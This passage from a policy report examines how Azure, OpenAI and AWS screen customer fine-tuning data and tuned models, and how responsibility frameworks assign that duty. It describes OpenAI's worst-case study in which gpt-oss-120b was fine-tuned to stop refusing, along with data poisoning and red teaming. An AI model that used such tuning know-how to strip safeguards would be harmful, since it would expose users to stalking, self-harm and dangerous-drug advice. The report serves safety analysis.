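Microsoft designed both checks to reveal as little as possible. They run in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geography as the customer's Azure resource. Microsoft doesn't store the training data for the checks, although the uploaded file stays in the customer's storage until the customer deletes it. Microsoft keeps only the evaluation's final verdict, "deployable or not deployable".

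Keeping only the verdict protects privacy but makes it harder to learn from mistakes. Suppose a tuned model passes and later gives a teenager instructions for self-harm. Microsoft's log would show that the model had passed, but not which questions the test had asked or by how much the model had passed. Microsoft could test the model again if the customer hadn't deleted it, but it would no longer have the original test.

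It is unclear how much of this guidance still applies. It is labeled as a preview and names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4. Azure's list for May 2026 also included GPT-4.1 and several open-weight models. OpenSkillIndex's *Agent-Skills microsoft-foundry-classic*, a third-party index, places the page in the documentation for the older Foundry.

Newer documents confirm that checks continue but give fewer details. An April 2026 copy of Microsoft's transparency note still described additional evaluation steps for training and outputs, with thresholds that customers can't modify. Microsoft's current tuning guide also mentions safety evaluations in connection with paused jobs. Neither document lists the categories, so the four from 2025 may have changed.

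The documentation is least clear about open-weight models. The transparency note is about Azure's OpenAI models, so it may not apply to a file used to tune Llama 3.3. Microsoft's privacy page covers a wider group, Azure Direct Models, but it mentions the test of the tuned model and not the scan of the file, so a customer tuning Llama can't tell from these documents whether Azure scans the customer's data.

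### OpenAI's checks on its own service

OpenAI tests tuned models in 13 categories, compared with Microsoft's four. One of the 13, "illicit", covers instructions for illegal acts, and OpenAI's example is how to shoplift. A model that had learned to write the bank password emails would be more likely to fail OpenAI's tests than Microsoft's.

OpenAI defines four of its 13 categories by referring to its own policies, so having more categories doesn't always make the standard clearer. It defines "propaganda", for example, as praise or assistance for an ideology "that violates our policies". A political party that wanted to fine-tune a model on its speeches couldn't tell from this definition whether the model would pass.

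Each category has a pass threshold, which OpenAI doesn't publish. A customer whose model fails can see the results for each category in the job's record. OpenAI suggests using these results to decide what to retrain. It also recommends drawing ideas for extra training data from its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and links to the May 2024 version.

OpenAI also tells customers to run their own evaluations, and its guide links to its documentation on evals. But according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*, its Evals platform was due to shut down on November 30, 2026. Customers can move to another tool, Promptfoo, but they have to read a different page to learn that they should.

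The guide doesn't mention a scan of the training file. The evidence for one comes from customers' complaints about "unsafe training file" errors. The thread *Fine-tuning blocked* lists rejected jobs for GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4o mini, and says that many other threads report the same error without a clear explanation from OpenAI. A second person in the thread complained that OpenAI could block a dataset a month after the customer had put time and money into it.

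The test of the finished model has produced similar complaints. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a customer reported repeating an old job with the same data and settings, but the new model failed where the first had passed. The training data was made up of data-analysis questions and plans for answering them. A reply said that OpenAI had rolled out an update to stop this happening again and advised waiting a day or two, so a fault may have caused the failure. A list of threads on OpenAI's developer forum includes a May 2026 complaint that a check called "refusals_v3" was failing with internal errors. None of the 13 published categories has that name.

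Posts like these are poor evidence of how well the checks work, because people whose jobs go through have no reason to post and outsiders can't inspect the files. The posts do show that OpenAI's checks run, that the outcome for the same data can change, and that customers have trouble finding out why.

Fewer and fewer jobs go through these checks as OpenAI closes its fine-tuning service. OpenAI's guide lists GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano for supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method of training on example answers. OpenAI scheduled nano to shut down on October 23, 2026, which leaves the other two. Reinforcement fine-tuning was available only for o4-mini, which had the same shutdown date, so no model appears to be left for that method.

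Microsoft, by contrast, has extended support for tuning some of the same models. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, a post on Microsoft's Foundry blog, davevoutila (2026) wrote that current customers could keep tuning those two models there and that hundreds of customers were using tuned versions. If a customer moves a GPT-4.1 project from OpenAI to Azure, the base model stays the same, but the published safety categories fall from 13 to the four in Microsoft's older guidance.

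### How AWS changed its privacy promise

AWS now describes zero operator access on Bedrock as "subject to" exceptions for detecting abuse. The exceptions grew out of the contentious question of whether anyone should keep and read what customers send to the most capable models. AWS has answered that question in two ways since June 2026.

That month, Anthropic introduced a retention policy for its new Claude Fable model. It applied to organisations that had previously had zero data retention (nobody stored their prompts and answers), including those using Claude through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft. According to its documentation at the time, AWS required customers of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to choose a setting called "provider_data_share". By choosing it, they instructed AWS to retain their data and share it with Anthropic.

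The models were available for three days. On June 12, AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw them for all users, citing a US government export control directive (InfoQ, 2026). Some customers had already switched on data sharing for their whole account, and InfoQ advised them to restore zero retention.

By November, AWS was offering Fable again on different terms. According to AWS's *Data retention*, customers of Claude Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2 must accept a setting called "aws_review". AWS keeps their prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and its staff may review them, but Anthropic doesn't receive them. The old sharing setting still exists, but AWS says it doesn't share content with model developers "today". AWS had given up its promise about developer access, and it then restored that promise but made an exception to its promise about staff access.

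AWS tells customers that they "always control" their retention policy. They can refuse retention, but Bedrock then blocks their requests to the model.

The rules for OpenAI's models are less strict. AWS keeps only the traffic that a classifier has flagged, for up to 30 days, so that software can examine it for abuse. Eligible customers can ask for an exemption. Some large customers have an exemption for Fable until December 31, 2026. AWS plans to let these customers hold the encryption keys and provide the storage for their retained data, which would give them some control without ending retention.

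This weakens the argument that confidentiality makes screening impossible. AWS had made a strong privacy promise, but when a developer wanted more oversight of a powerful model, AWS found an arrangement it could sell to businesses. A host could make a similar arrangement for training files, for example by scanning all of them and letting staff read only the flagged lines.

AWS doesn't appear to have done so. Its retention settings concern the prompts and outputs of "inference requests", which are requests to a finished model, and AWS mentions neither training data nor tuned models. The stricter monitoring also misses the models that Bedrock's customers have been able to tune. AWS exempts gpt-oss-20b by name, and customers can tune that model on Bedrock. Claude 3 Haiku, which AWS has since withdrawn, was older than Fable and kept its previous terms. Qwen3 32B and Amazon's Nova aren't on the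 list of models with special retention rules.

Child sexual abuse material is a separate exception, and it isn't limited to particular models. When AWS's software flags an image, AWS blocks the request and may store the image and have it reviewed, solely to determine what it is. AWS may also report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US organisation that collects such reports, or to another authority. AWS doesn't describe this detection for training files either, although some can contain images.

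### What a described check commits the host to

Microsoft and OpenAI state outright what their checks do. On Azure, a job with harmful data "will fail", and OpenAI "blocks" a model that fails its test. AWS mostly writes that it "may" detect, store, review or report. Customers can rely more on Microsoft's wording, because it would be proved wrong if a file full of extreme violence went through. Even so, Microsoft's and OpenAI's descriptions leave the companies a great deal of freedom.

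None of these hosts' documents gives an error rate. Readers would need both the share of harmful files that the check misses and the share of harmless files that it rejects. As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 100,000 files are harmful, and that a scan catches 90% of those and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest. It would stop 90 harmful files, miss ten, and reject 999 harmless ones. A fairly accurate scan could therefore fill a forum with justified complaints, and no one could tell from those complaints how many harmful files it misses.

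Customers cannot change the thresholds, but Microsoft could raise the severity at which a file fails, and its sentence about harmful content "above the specified severity level" would still be true. Keeping the exact level secret may not achieve much on Azure, since a customer can find it by changing a file and resubmitting it for free.

The hosts also do not promise to continue these checks. Microsoft published its detailed description of them as a preview, and OpenAI will have no new fine-tuning jobs to check once its service closes. OpenAI normally gives customers at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, but it makes no similar commitment about its safety tests, so it could drop a category from them without notice.

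Finally, a check can stop a job without the public learning of it. Microsoft could use Azure's verdicts to count how many tuned models it blocks each year, but its documents on these checks give no such figure. They also describe no further step when a customer fails repeatedly. Under the fine-tuning guidance, a customer who keeps uploading instructions for violence will get the same message each time, asking them to fix the data and try again. Microsoft may well have a further step that it doesn't describe there, since it does monitor prompts for patterns of abuse.

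## What the model developer keeps and what it passes on

A model developer has most of its influence over fine-tuning before any customer uploads a file. It decides whether customers may tune the model, which hosts may offer tuning, what terms hosts and customers must accept, and how much testing to do before release. The developer of a closed model can change any of these decisions later, but the developer of an open-weight model mostly can't, because other people already have copies.

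### One Claude model on one host

Anthropic kept tight control over fine-tuning for Claude 3 Haiku. According to Anthropic's *Fine-tune Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024), fine-tuning began in July 2024 only in AWS's Oregon region, and customers had to ask AWS for access. AWS opened it to all Bedrock customers that November. Bedrock was then the only fully managed service for tuning Claude models, according to AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024).

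Anthropic also wrote that its tuning technique "preserves the Claude 3 model family's low risk of harmful outputs". This suggests that Anthropic contributed to the training method that AWS ran, which would give it more control than a written policy does. But the announcement includes no test results to support its claim about risk, only figures on how useful tuning is. In one example, Anthropic tuned Haiku to spot insults, threats and explicit content in online comments, and accuracy rose from 81.5% to 99.6%. The training file presumably contained many insults and threats. Azure rejected Ayala's classifier data over similar content, so a scan like Azure's might have blocked Anthropic's file too.

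AWS did check tuning jobs on Anthropic's behalf. AWS's *Troubleshooting model customization issues* includes an error message for jobs that "automated tests" have flagged as possibly inconsistent with Anthropic's licence terms, though AWS's pages on abuse detection and data retention don't mention these checks. AWS tells customers who get the message to make sure their training data contains nothing inconsistent with Anthropic's usage policies. This comes much closer to telling customers to screen for harm than anything on AWS's data preparation page, but customers would probably read it only after a job had failed.

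AWS doesn't explain which parts of Anthropic's policy the tests cover, how strict the tests are or who wrote them. It lists no such error for any other developer's terms. AWS may screen other jobs without mentioning it, but the simplest explanation is that Anthropic wanted a check and AWS built one. If so, a developer that can't see the training data can still have the host check it.

### Who enforces Anthropic's policy

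A customer who tuned Claude on Bedrock had to follow both AWS's rules and Anthropic's. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* reproduces an August 2025 version of Anthropic's terms. Anthropic is the seller, although AWS hosts the model, and customers must follow Anthropic's Usage Policy when using it. Anthropic can ask customers to verify who they are and how they use the model, and it can suspend those who break the policy. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* classify tuning data as "Customer Content", like prompts and answers, so the customer keeps the rights to the data and Anthropic must treat it as confidential.

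Developers can also make exceptions to their policies. In *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock*, two AWS engineers advise customers with sensitive work, such as police analysts and content moderators, to read the developer's policy before building anything. Some restrictions are absolute, but the developer can lift others through an approval process. A similar process for training data on Azure could have helped Ayala.

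AWS does much of the enforcement. It may look for activity that breaks its own terms or a model developer's, and may email the customer to ask about it. If the customer has broken the terms or doesn't answer, AWS may suspend access to one model or to all of Bedrock. AWS therefore holds most of the evidence about whether customers follow the policy Anthropic writes.

Anthropic used to receive a little of that evidence. In its September 2024 terms for Bedrock, Anthropic (2024) told customers that it had no access to their prompts or answers but was notified of how much they used the service and "if harmful content is submitted". Anthropic could therefore learn that a customer had submitted something harmful, but not whether it was a bomb recipe or a scene from a thriller. It could then question the customer or require AWS to suspend the account. The terms covered fine-tuning, so a flagged training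 file might have triggered a notification too.

The August 2025 terms no longer include that passage, and customers can't tell from them whether the notifications continue. Cohere, another developer on Bedrock, receives usage data such as volume but no customer data, except what customers share when they ask for support.

Anthropic, however, can now designate its most sensitive models as "Covered Models". Customers who use them agree that Anthropic can retain and review their prompts, answers and "other data" about their use, including on other companies' clouds. For Claude Fable, AWS currently does this kind of review itself and doesn't pass the content on. If Anthropic let customers fine-tune a Covered Model, "other data" might include the training file.

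### Developers' terms on Azure

On Azure, Microsoft passes model developers' rules on to customers. It publishes a page of extra terms for some of the models it sells, and it gives xAI, Meta and Black Forest Labs, which makes image generators, the right to enforce their own terms directly against customers. The page has no section for OpenAI, so a customer who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 on Azure seems to be accountable only to Microsoft. This is consistent with Microsoft's promise not to share training data with OpenAI.

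Under Meta's terms, customers may not use Llama, or "allow others to use" it, for "activities that present a risk of death or bodily harm". Suppose a company fine-tunes Llama on ordinary support chats and accidentally weakens its refusals, and the chatbot then helps a stranger hurt someone. It is debatable whether the company "allowed" this, since it didn't know the refusals were weaker. Meta's terms don't require customers to test for weaker refusals, and leave them to work out how to prevent the banned uses.

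Black Forest Labs' terms are more specific and expressly cover fine-tuned versions of its models. Customers must either filter for unlawful content or review the model's output before distributing it. They must also monitor their own users for abuse and cut off any user whom Black Forest Labs reasonably suspects of breaking the rules. They may not upload pictures of people without consent, which would rule out fine-tuning a model on such pictures.

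Unlike most of the hosts' own documents, these terms name the customer and give it specific tasks. But the main tasks concern what the tuned model produces, and apart from the rule about photos, the terms don't require the customer to check what goes into it. Black Forest Labs would also have trouble noticing a breach, because the terms don't give it access to the customer's images.

### What comes with gpt-oss

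In August 2025, OpenAI released the weights of two models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and redistribute them. In its two-sentence *Usage Policy* for gpt-oss-20b, OpenAI says it hopes people will use its tools "safely, responsibly, and democratically", and users agree to "comply with all applicable law". The pharmacist's morphine chat is legal, so a customer who tunes the model on it does not violate the policy.

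OpenAI sets no special conditions for hosts either, and AWS has added gpt-oss to its tuning services more than once. AWS announced one of these additions in February in *Amazon Bedrock reinforcement fine-tuning adds support for open-weight models with OpenAI-compatible APIs* (2026). For Alibaba's Qwen models, which AWS itself sells, the developer's "additional terms" on Bedrock consist of links to the models' pages and licences, while Anthropic's terms on the same page run to 13 sections.

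Most of OpenAI's guidance is in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), which describes how the company built and tested the models. OpenAI warns that attackers could fine-tune the models to remove their refusals, and that it could not then add protections or revoke access. It says that some businesses "will need to implement extra safeguards" to match the protections around its own products, and that others who build with the models will "make and implement their own decisions" about safety.

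Some of the advice is more practical. Developers shouldn't show users the model's unfiltered reasoning, because it can contain language that doesn't meet OpenAI's safety standards. They can also fine-tune the model to resist any prompts found to get around its refusals. This is good advice for someone who knows there is a problem, but it doesn't help a customer who has accidentally weakened the refusals and is pleased with how the model performs.

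In a help article, OpenAI says it doesn't receive the data people send to copies of gpt-oss they host themselves, and that it gives no technical support for copies hosted by others. It has a form for reporting gpt-oss output that "violates our policies". If someone reported a tuned model that helped stalkers, OpenAI could contact the host but couldn't switch the model off. A developer has much more control over a closed model. Anthropic, for example, had AWS withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5.

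OpenAI has also released two open-weight models that would suit screening because they classify text according to a policy the user writes (*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025). The pharmacy chain could write a policy against giving strangers doses of dangerous drugs and run all 50,000 chats through the classifier on its own machines. That might catch the morphine chat without any outsider reading the prescriptions. But no one who tunes or hosts gpt-oss has to use the classifier.

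### OpenAI's test of deliberately harmful tuning

Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone could make it. Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often the released version refused unsafe requests, which reveals little about a model that anyone can change. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) instead took the role of a skilled group of attackers with strong training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but not the means to build such a model from scratch.

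The team trained gpt-oss-120b to stop refusing requests and to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. It then compared the results with other open-weight models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that OpenAI had judged to be below "High" capability. A model with "High" capability could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Refusals of unsafe requests fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The capability training had a smaller effect. In biology the tuned model improved substantially, partly because it no longer refused, but it beat o3 on only one of OpenAI's internal tests, by one point. It was roughly level with o3 on a separate set of tests from SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit. Its hacking skills barely changed. OpenAI concluded that even this version fell short of its High capability threshold and that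 releasing the model would add little to what existing open-weight models could do. These findings contributed to its decision to publish the weights.

This is stronger evidence than any host has published about its screening. OpenAI also had outsiders review the method. METR (a non-profit that evaluates AI models), SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 the reviewers marked as most urgent.

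Wallace and colleagues acknowledge several of the study's limits. They didn't give the rival open-weight models the same harmful training, so they probably underestimated what those models could do. Their training dataset was fairly small, and a real attacker might do better with more data. They also warn that if each developer checks only whether its model is much more dangerous than the last one, small increases in risk could still add up to a dangerous level.

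For ordinary fine-tuning, the study's more important limit is that it focused on catastrophic harm. A model without refusals can coach a stalker or encourage a teenager to self-harm, even if it has no unusual skill in biology or hacking. OpenAI showed that a customer could remove the model's refusals almost completely, and released it because the worst outcomes still looked unlikely. That may well have been the right decision, but it leaves whoever runs the tuning job responsible for preventing the more common harms.

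Some of the resources the study gave its imaginary attacker are also easier to get now. The team mainly used reinforcement fine-tuning, the method with a grader. According to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026), customers can tune gpt-oss-120b this way without managing any infrastructure. A customer therefore no longer needs its own cluster of chips to attempt harmful fine-tuning, although AWS's service differs from OpenAI's internal training system and AWS may stop harmful jobs.

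### Whether guidance is enough

OpenAI could argue that it has done its part for gpt-oss. It filtered hazardous material out of the original training data, taught the model to refuse, tested the worst case it could think of and published the results with a warning. It can't inspect a job on Bedrock or foresee every use of a model that will end up in what it calls "a wide range of systems". A hospice, a games studio and a police force would need different limits, so no single rule from OpenAI would suit all three.

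This is a good defence against the charge that OpenAI should police individual uses, but a weaker one against charges about the model itself. OpenAI knew from its own measurements that tuning can remove refusals, whether or not it foresaw the pharmacy's chatbot. It also knows how the model behaves before tuning. In one of OpenAI's harder sets of test conversations, gpt-oss-120b avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time when users expressed an intent to self-harm, but only 69% of the time when they asked about non-violent illegal acts. A host that tested a tuned copy without knowing these results might blame the customer's data for failures the original model already had.

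OpenAI could therefore give hosts a test to run on tuned copies of gpt-oss, like the one it uses on its own tuning service, with the base model's scores for comparison. It could share the questions privately with the large hosts, so that customers couldn't train models to pass the test.

A developer could also use the licence to require, for instance, that any company selling tuning of the model screen training data or test the result. AWS, Microsoft and Nebius would probably comply because they have lawyers and a business to protect, though a lone attacker with a downloaded copy would ignore the requirement. Many customers who weaken refusals by accident use services like theirs, so the checks would cover them. The developer would only need to ask the host for evidence that it runs the check, and wouldn't need to see any customer's data.

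The main objection to a screening condition is commercial. Many businesses like Apache 2.0 because they already know it and it has few requirements. If OpenAI added a screening condition and Alibaba didn't, some hosts would promote Qwen instead, and fine-tuning would continue without screening. A developer acting alone might therefore lose users and prevent little harm. The condition would work better if it applied to every developer's models, which would take an industry standard or a law.

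## Responsibility models written for AI as a whole

Before setting a standard on screening, the industry would have to settle who is responsible for it. Four general models of responsibility for AI could provide an answer. Microsoft and Google have each published one, the Coalition for Secure AI released another in May 2026, and the Cloud Security Alliance updated its own in June. They cover all kinds of AI systems, from office assistants to models that a company trains from scratch, so fine-tuning is only a small part of each.

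The pharmacy chain wants to tune GPT-4.1 on Azure with 50,000 old chats, one of which explains how to give a very high dose of morphine. Who would have to look for that chat under each responsibility model?

### Microsoft's platform layer

Microsoft divides an AI system into three layers. The platform layer runs the model and makes it available to other software. The application layer is the product people use, such as a chatbot, along with any plugins and data it draws on. The usage layer covers who can log in, what the company allows users to do, and what training they get. Whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security.

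Microsoft's *AI security and Zero Trust* includes a short version of the diagram that lists "tuning" and "training data governance" in the platform layer. Who is responsible for that layer depends on the type of service. A company that rents machines and brings its own model secures its models, data and applications, so it is responsible for the platform layer. On a managed platform such as Azure AI, the customer secures its own application and how people use it, which seems to leave most of the platform layer to Microsoft. With a finished product such as Copilot, the customer only manages how people use it and secures the data involved.

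Hosted fine-tuning runs on a managed platform, so on this reading Microsoft governs the pharmacy's training data and should look for the morphine chat. Azure's scan of training files would be part of that duty. But Microsoft doesn't define "training data governance", which could cover only the data behind the base model. The usage layer, which is the customer's on a managed platform, also includes "data security and governance". The archived chats are clearly the pharmacy's data, but Microsoft doesn't explain whether uploading them as training data moves them to another layer. The rule about who performs the task doesn't resolve the question either, because the pharmacy picks the examples and Microsoft runs the training.

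Microsoft's longer explanation of the layers is mainly about finished models. It calls for a safety system that filters harmful requests and answers, and mentions training data only as something to safeguard.

Microsoft also advises customers to "configure before customize", which means starting with finished products, moving to a managed platform if those don't meet their needs, and building custom models only if they have deep expertise in data science and in the security, privacy and ethics of AI. This is good safety advice, since a model that nobody fine-tunes keeps refusing what it was trained to refuse. If the pharmacy could get what it wanted by writing better instructions for an existing model, it wouldn't have a training file to screen.

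It is less clear whether fine-tuning counts as building a custom model. Fine-tuning on Azure takes as few as ten examples and no training code, so most customers would probably see it as ordinary use of a managed platform. If it does count, Microsoft sells fine-tuning to many customers who lack the expertise it recommends for building custom models.

### Creator, consumer or both

Google's Secure AI Framework divides responsibility between two roles. According to Google's *Risks*, Model Creators "train or develop AI models for use by themselves or others", and Model Consumers use models to build products. Google marks each risk with the role that can mitigate it, by which it means the role responsible for the relevant safeguards. For data poisoning, Google lists only the Model Creator.

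The pharmacy fits both descriptions because it is having a model made for its own use and building a chatbot with that model. OpenAI and Microsoft could also count as the Creator. OpenAI trained the base model, and Microsoft's machines do the tuning, so "those who train" literally describes Microsoft. Curry and Beanish's paper on the same framework appears to count tuning customers as Creators, but it doesn't rule out OpenAI or Microsoft.

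If the pharmacy counted as a Consumer, it would have to check the model's output before passing it on to users, but would have no duty to prevent poisoning. If it counted as a Creator, it would also have to clean its training data.

Another of Google's risks, "Unauthorized Training Data", comes closer to harmful tuning. It includes any data that violates "policies, contracts, or regulations", and Google assigns it to Creators too. Google's examples are personal data used without consent, unlicensed copyrighted work and legally restricted data. Instructions for stalking would probably also qualify if the host's terms banned them, as Nebius' terms seem to. The morphine chat probably wouldn't, because it breaks no obvious rule once the nurse's name is removed. Google therefore makes Creators responsible for keeping harmful data out only where another rule already forbids it.

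### One accountable party per activity

The Coalition for Secure AI is a project of AI and security companies under OASIS, a standards body. Cisco, Intel, Meta, Anthropic, IBM and other companies contributed to its responsibility framework, which is meant to stop the parties involved in an AI system from shifting blame to one another. In its announcement, the Coalition for Secure AI (2026) says that after a system causes harm, the model provider blames the configuration, the cloud provider blames the customer, and the application team blames the model.

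The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework, V1.0* (2026) has five layers:

- AI Business and Usage covers company policy, staff training and the regulations of a particular industry.
- AI Information covers data, including who may use it and which outside AI tools employees paste it into.
- AI Application is the product built on the model.
- AI Platform covers the services that run models, and the Coalition explicitly includes fine-tuning here.
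- AI Model Provider covers the development of foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build on.

The central rule is "exactly one accountable party per activity". Other parties can be responsible for doing the work or can support it. The table shows the Coalition's assignments for the activities closest to fine-tuning, but leaves out the column for companies that supply software for AI agents.

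| Activity | Model provider | Cloud or platform provider | Application developer | End user or organisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuning and customization | Accountable | Support | Responsible | Support |
| Model safety and security systems | Accountable | Support | Support | Not involved |
| Content filtering and moderation | Accountable | Support | Support | Responsible |
| Application safety systems | Support | Support | Accountable | Responsible |
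| AI compute infrastructure | Support | Accountable | Support | Not involved |

The most natural reading is that OpenAI is accountable for the pharmacy's fine-tuning job on Azure, the pharmacy is responsible for it, and Microsoft supports them. OpenAI would then be accountable for a job it can't inspect because of Microsoft's privacy promise, while Microsoft, which scans the file and can stop the job, would have only a supporting role. If the pharmacy tuned gpt-oss-20b on Bedrock instead, OpenAI would be accountable for a job it didn't know about.

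The pharmacy could also be the model provider. The Coalition for Secure AI includes in that role companies that tune models and companies that significantly modify existing ones "for distribution". The pharmacy tunes a model but doesn't distribute it, so it meets only the first half of the definition. Application developers use models unchanged or with "light customization". The examples of this include writing prompts and letting the model look things up in documents, but not fine-tuning.

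A third role, the data provider, supplies training data to others and must check its quality, origin, privacy and classification. This role may best describe a customer who uploads a file, but the Coalition's responsibility tables have no column for it, so a company with only this role can't be accountable for any activity the tables list.

The Coalition also divides duties by service level. On managed platforms such as Bedrock and Google's Vertex AI, it makes the customer responsible for "training data management" and "fine-tuning decisions". The host is responsible for encryption, computing infrastructure and "basic guardrails", among other things. So the customer decides whether to tune and manages the data, while the model provider is accountable for the tuning. These assignments could be compatible if the model provider is accountable only for whether the tuning method works properly,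 but the Coalition doesn't explain how they fit together. It also doesn't define "training data management", which could include screening for harm or could just mean keeping the files in order.

The framework does have a detailed list of duties for "training data governance". Model providers must verify sources and licences, test for bias, protect privacy and track where the data came from. But the list is for foundation models, and the Coalition names companies such as OpenAI and Meta as the main parties, so it doesn't cover fine-tuning data such as a pharmacy's old chats. The Coalition also presents the topic as missing from earlier three-layer models, including Microsoft's. That is a little unfair, because Microsoft's diagram lists training data governance by name, though without explaining it.

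None of the framework's tables has a row for screening a customer's training data. The omission looks deliberate, because the Coalition limits its scope to security. A note near the end of the document excludes safety, along with "content safety concerns like hateful or abusive content", malware and phishing. Readers could easily miss the omission, since the announcement opens with an AI system that "causes harm" and the tables include rows for content filtering and model safety.

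The Coalition doesn't assign data poisoning to a single party either. In an appendix, it suggests giving the framework to an AI system as instructions and then asking the system questions. One sample question is who in the five layers owns each risk on Google's list, which includes data poisoning. The instructions include "never leave accountability ambiguous", but the Coalition doesn't provide its own answer for data poisoning, so the answer depends on the output of the reader's AI system.

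### Evidence, consequences and AWS

The Coalition for Secure AI wants evidence for each assignment of responsibility, which is more than Microsoft or Google ask for in their responsibility models. The minimum for a cloud or platform provider is a SOC 2 Type II report, a summary of penetration tests and commitments on how it handles incidents. A SOC 2 Type II report is an outside auditor's opinion on whether a company's security measures worked over a period of time. In a penetration test, people try to break into a system with its owner's permission. A provider could supply all three without ever checking a training file for harmful content.

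Model providers have to provide more AI-specific evidence, including documents about their training data and the results of red teaming, where testers try to make a model misbehave. The Coalition's longer list for the platform layer adds a host's guardrail settings, and a companion workbook has more detailed requirements. Evidence about screening could fit under guardrails, but the Coalition doesn't name it there.

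The framework also sets no consequences for a party that fails in its duty. The Coalition leaves those to regulation, contracts and company policy, and tells organisations to cover them in their contracts. This is reasonable for a voluntary framework, since an industry project can't fine anyone, but naming OpenAI as accountable for a tuning job therefore has no effect unless a law or contract does the same.

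The Coalition also reports that AWS had published no responsibility model for AI when the framework came out. One of the framework's reviewers has an Amazon address, so the Coalition probably didn't overlook one. AWS's documentation for Nova describes safety as a shared responsibility but doesn't divide the duties. The Coalition's general table may therefore be the most specific division available to a customer tuning a model on Bedrock.

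### Who owns the controls on training data

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit known for its list of cloud security requirements, takes a more detailed approach. Its AI Controls Matrix is a catalogue of controls, or specific things an organisation should do. The new version has 247 controls in 18 domains and includes everything in the alliance's older cloud matrix (Bregkou, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*, 2026). *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (Virtualization Review, 2026) describes the additional controls as less important than the accompanying material for assessments and audits.

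The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) defines five roles. The pharmacy is an AI Customer, and also an Application Provider because it is building a chatbot. It might also be a Model Provider, a role that includes companies that train and distribute "fine-tuned" models. In offering Azure's tuning service, Microsoft is closest to an Orchestrated Service Provider, the alliance's term for a company that offers an AI platform. Microsoft would also be a Cloud Service Provider because it supplies the underlying machines.

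Five controls deal directly with training data, covering its origin, poisoning, privacy technology, dataset integrity, and relevance to the model's purpose. The control on poisoning makes all five roles responsible for vetting their data sources, auditing datasets, looking for anomalies and logging who changed what. This is the opposite of the Coalition's rule, and it makes it easy for each party to assume that another has done the work.

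The alliance then adds duties for particular roles:

- Platform providers should check data for outliers and suspicious changes "at source before submission to the AI system", according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Orchestrated Service Providers (OSP)* (2026).
- Customers should watch the model's output and report odd behaviour to the model provider. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* adds no further duty to check the data.
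- Model providers get no extra duties under the poisoning control. Under the control on integrity, though, they should build anomaly detection into the training process to catch possible poisoning, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)*.

These duties don't fit hosted fine-tuning well. The pharmacy's data comes from its own archive, which Microsoft can't inspect before the upload. The pharmacy can, but its additional duties begin once the model produces output. If the pharmacy reports odd behaviour to OpenAI, OpenAI has neither the training file nor the tuned model.

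The integrity control is more useful. It expressly covers fine-tuning data, and the Cloud Security Alliance tells platform providers to check the data's format and labels, and to look for duplicates, before "model training or fine tuning". A host that follows this guidance has to check the customer's file for problems, which makes it harder to argue that the file's contents are not its concern. But the checks listed are technical, so they wouldn't identify harmful text.

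None of the five controls mentions harmful content from the customer. The closest instruction, in the alliance's guidance on reusing live business data, is for all service providers to remove "sensitive or poisoned data" before training. The morphine chat is neither sensitive nor poisoned once the nurse's name is removed, so this instruction doesn't cover it.

In a control on acceptable use, the Cloud Security Alliance also tells every organisation to write rules on permissible "training sets" that take account of ethics and the law. The pharmacy could use such a rule to ban advice on dangerous doses, and would then have a reason to look for it. However, the pharmacy would be writing the rule for itself, and a customer who wanted a harmful model could write a different rule.

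The matrix also has a Model Security domain with 13 controls. Bregkou lists some of the threats it addresses, including poisoning, prompt injection, theft of model weights and unauthorised access. All of these are attacks on the model or its owner.

### Poisoning and harmful tuning

Data poisoning and harmful tuning can involve the same file. If a former employee breaks into the pharmacy's archive and adds the 200 answers about stalking, that is data poisoning, and the pharmacy is a victim. If another customer writes the same answers because it wants a chatbot that helps stalkers, the training would have much the same effect on the model, but the customer is the source of the danger.

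The usual definitions of data poisoning cover only the former employee, because a customer who writes its own harmful examples hasn't tampered with anything. Google describes poisoning as "altering data sources" to damage a model, skew its results or plant a hidden trigger. *Data Poisoning*, an entry in a catalogue of cloud threats from FINOS, an open-source group for the finance industry, describes data that someone has "tampered with". Google does include malicious insiders, but an insider is acting against the organisation that owns the data.

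The difference matters because many defences against poisoning look for tampering. A checksum, for example, is a short code computed from a file, and the code changes if anyone edits the file. If the pharmacy had recorded the checksum beforehand, it would expose the former employee's additions. The malicious customer's checksum would still match, and its records of where the data came from would be accurate. The table gives a rough idea of what each kind of check could catch.

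| Problem | Checksums and change logs | Search for anomalies | Scan for harmful content | Test of the tuned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An intruder adds stalking advice | Probably | Possibly | Possibly | Possibly |
| The customer writes the stalking advice | No | Unlikely if the whole file is similar | Possibly | Possibly |
| An honest customer overlooks the morphine chat | No | Unlikely | Possibly | Only if a question brings it out |
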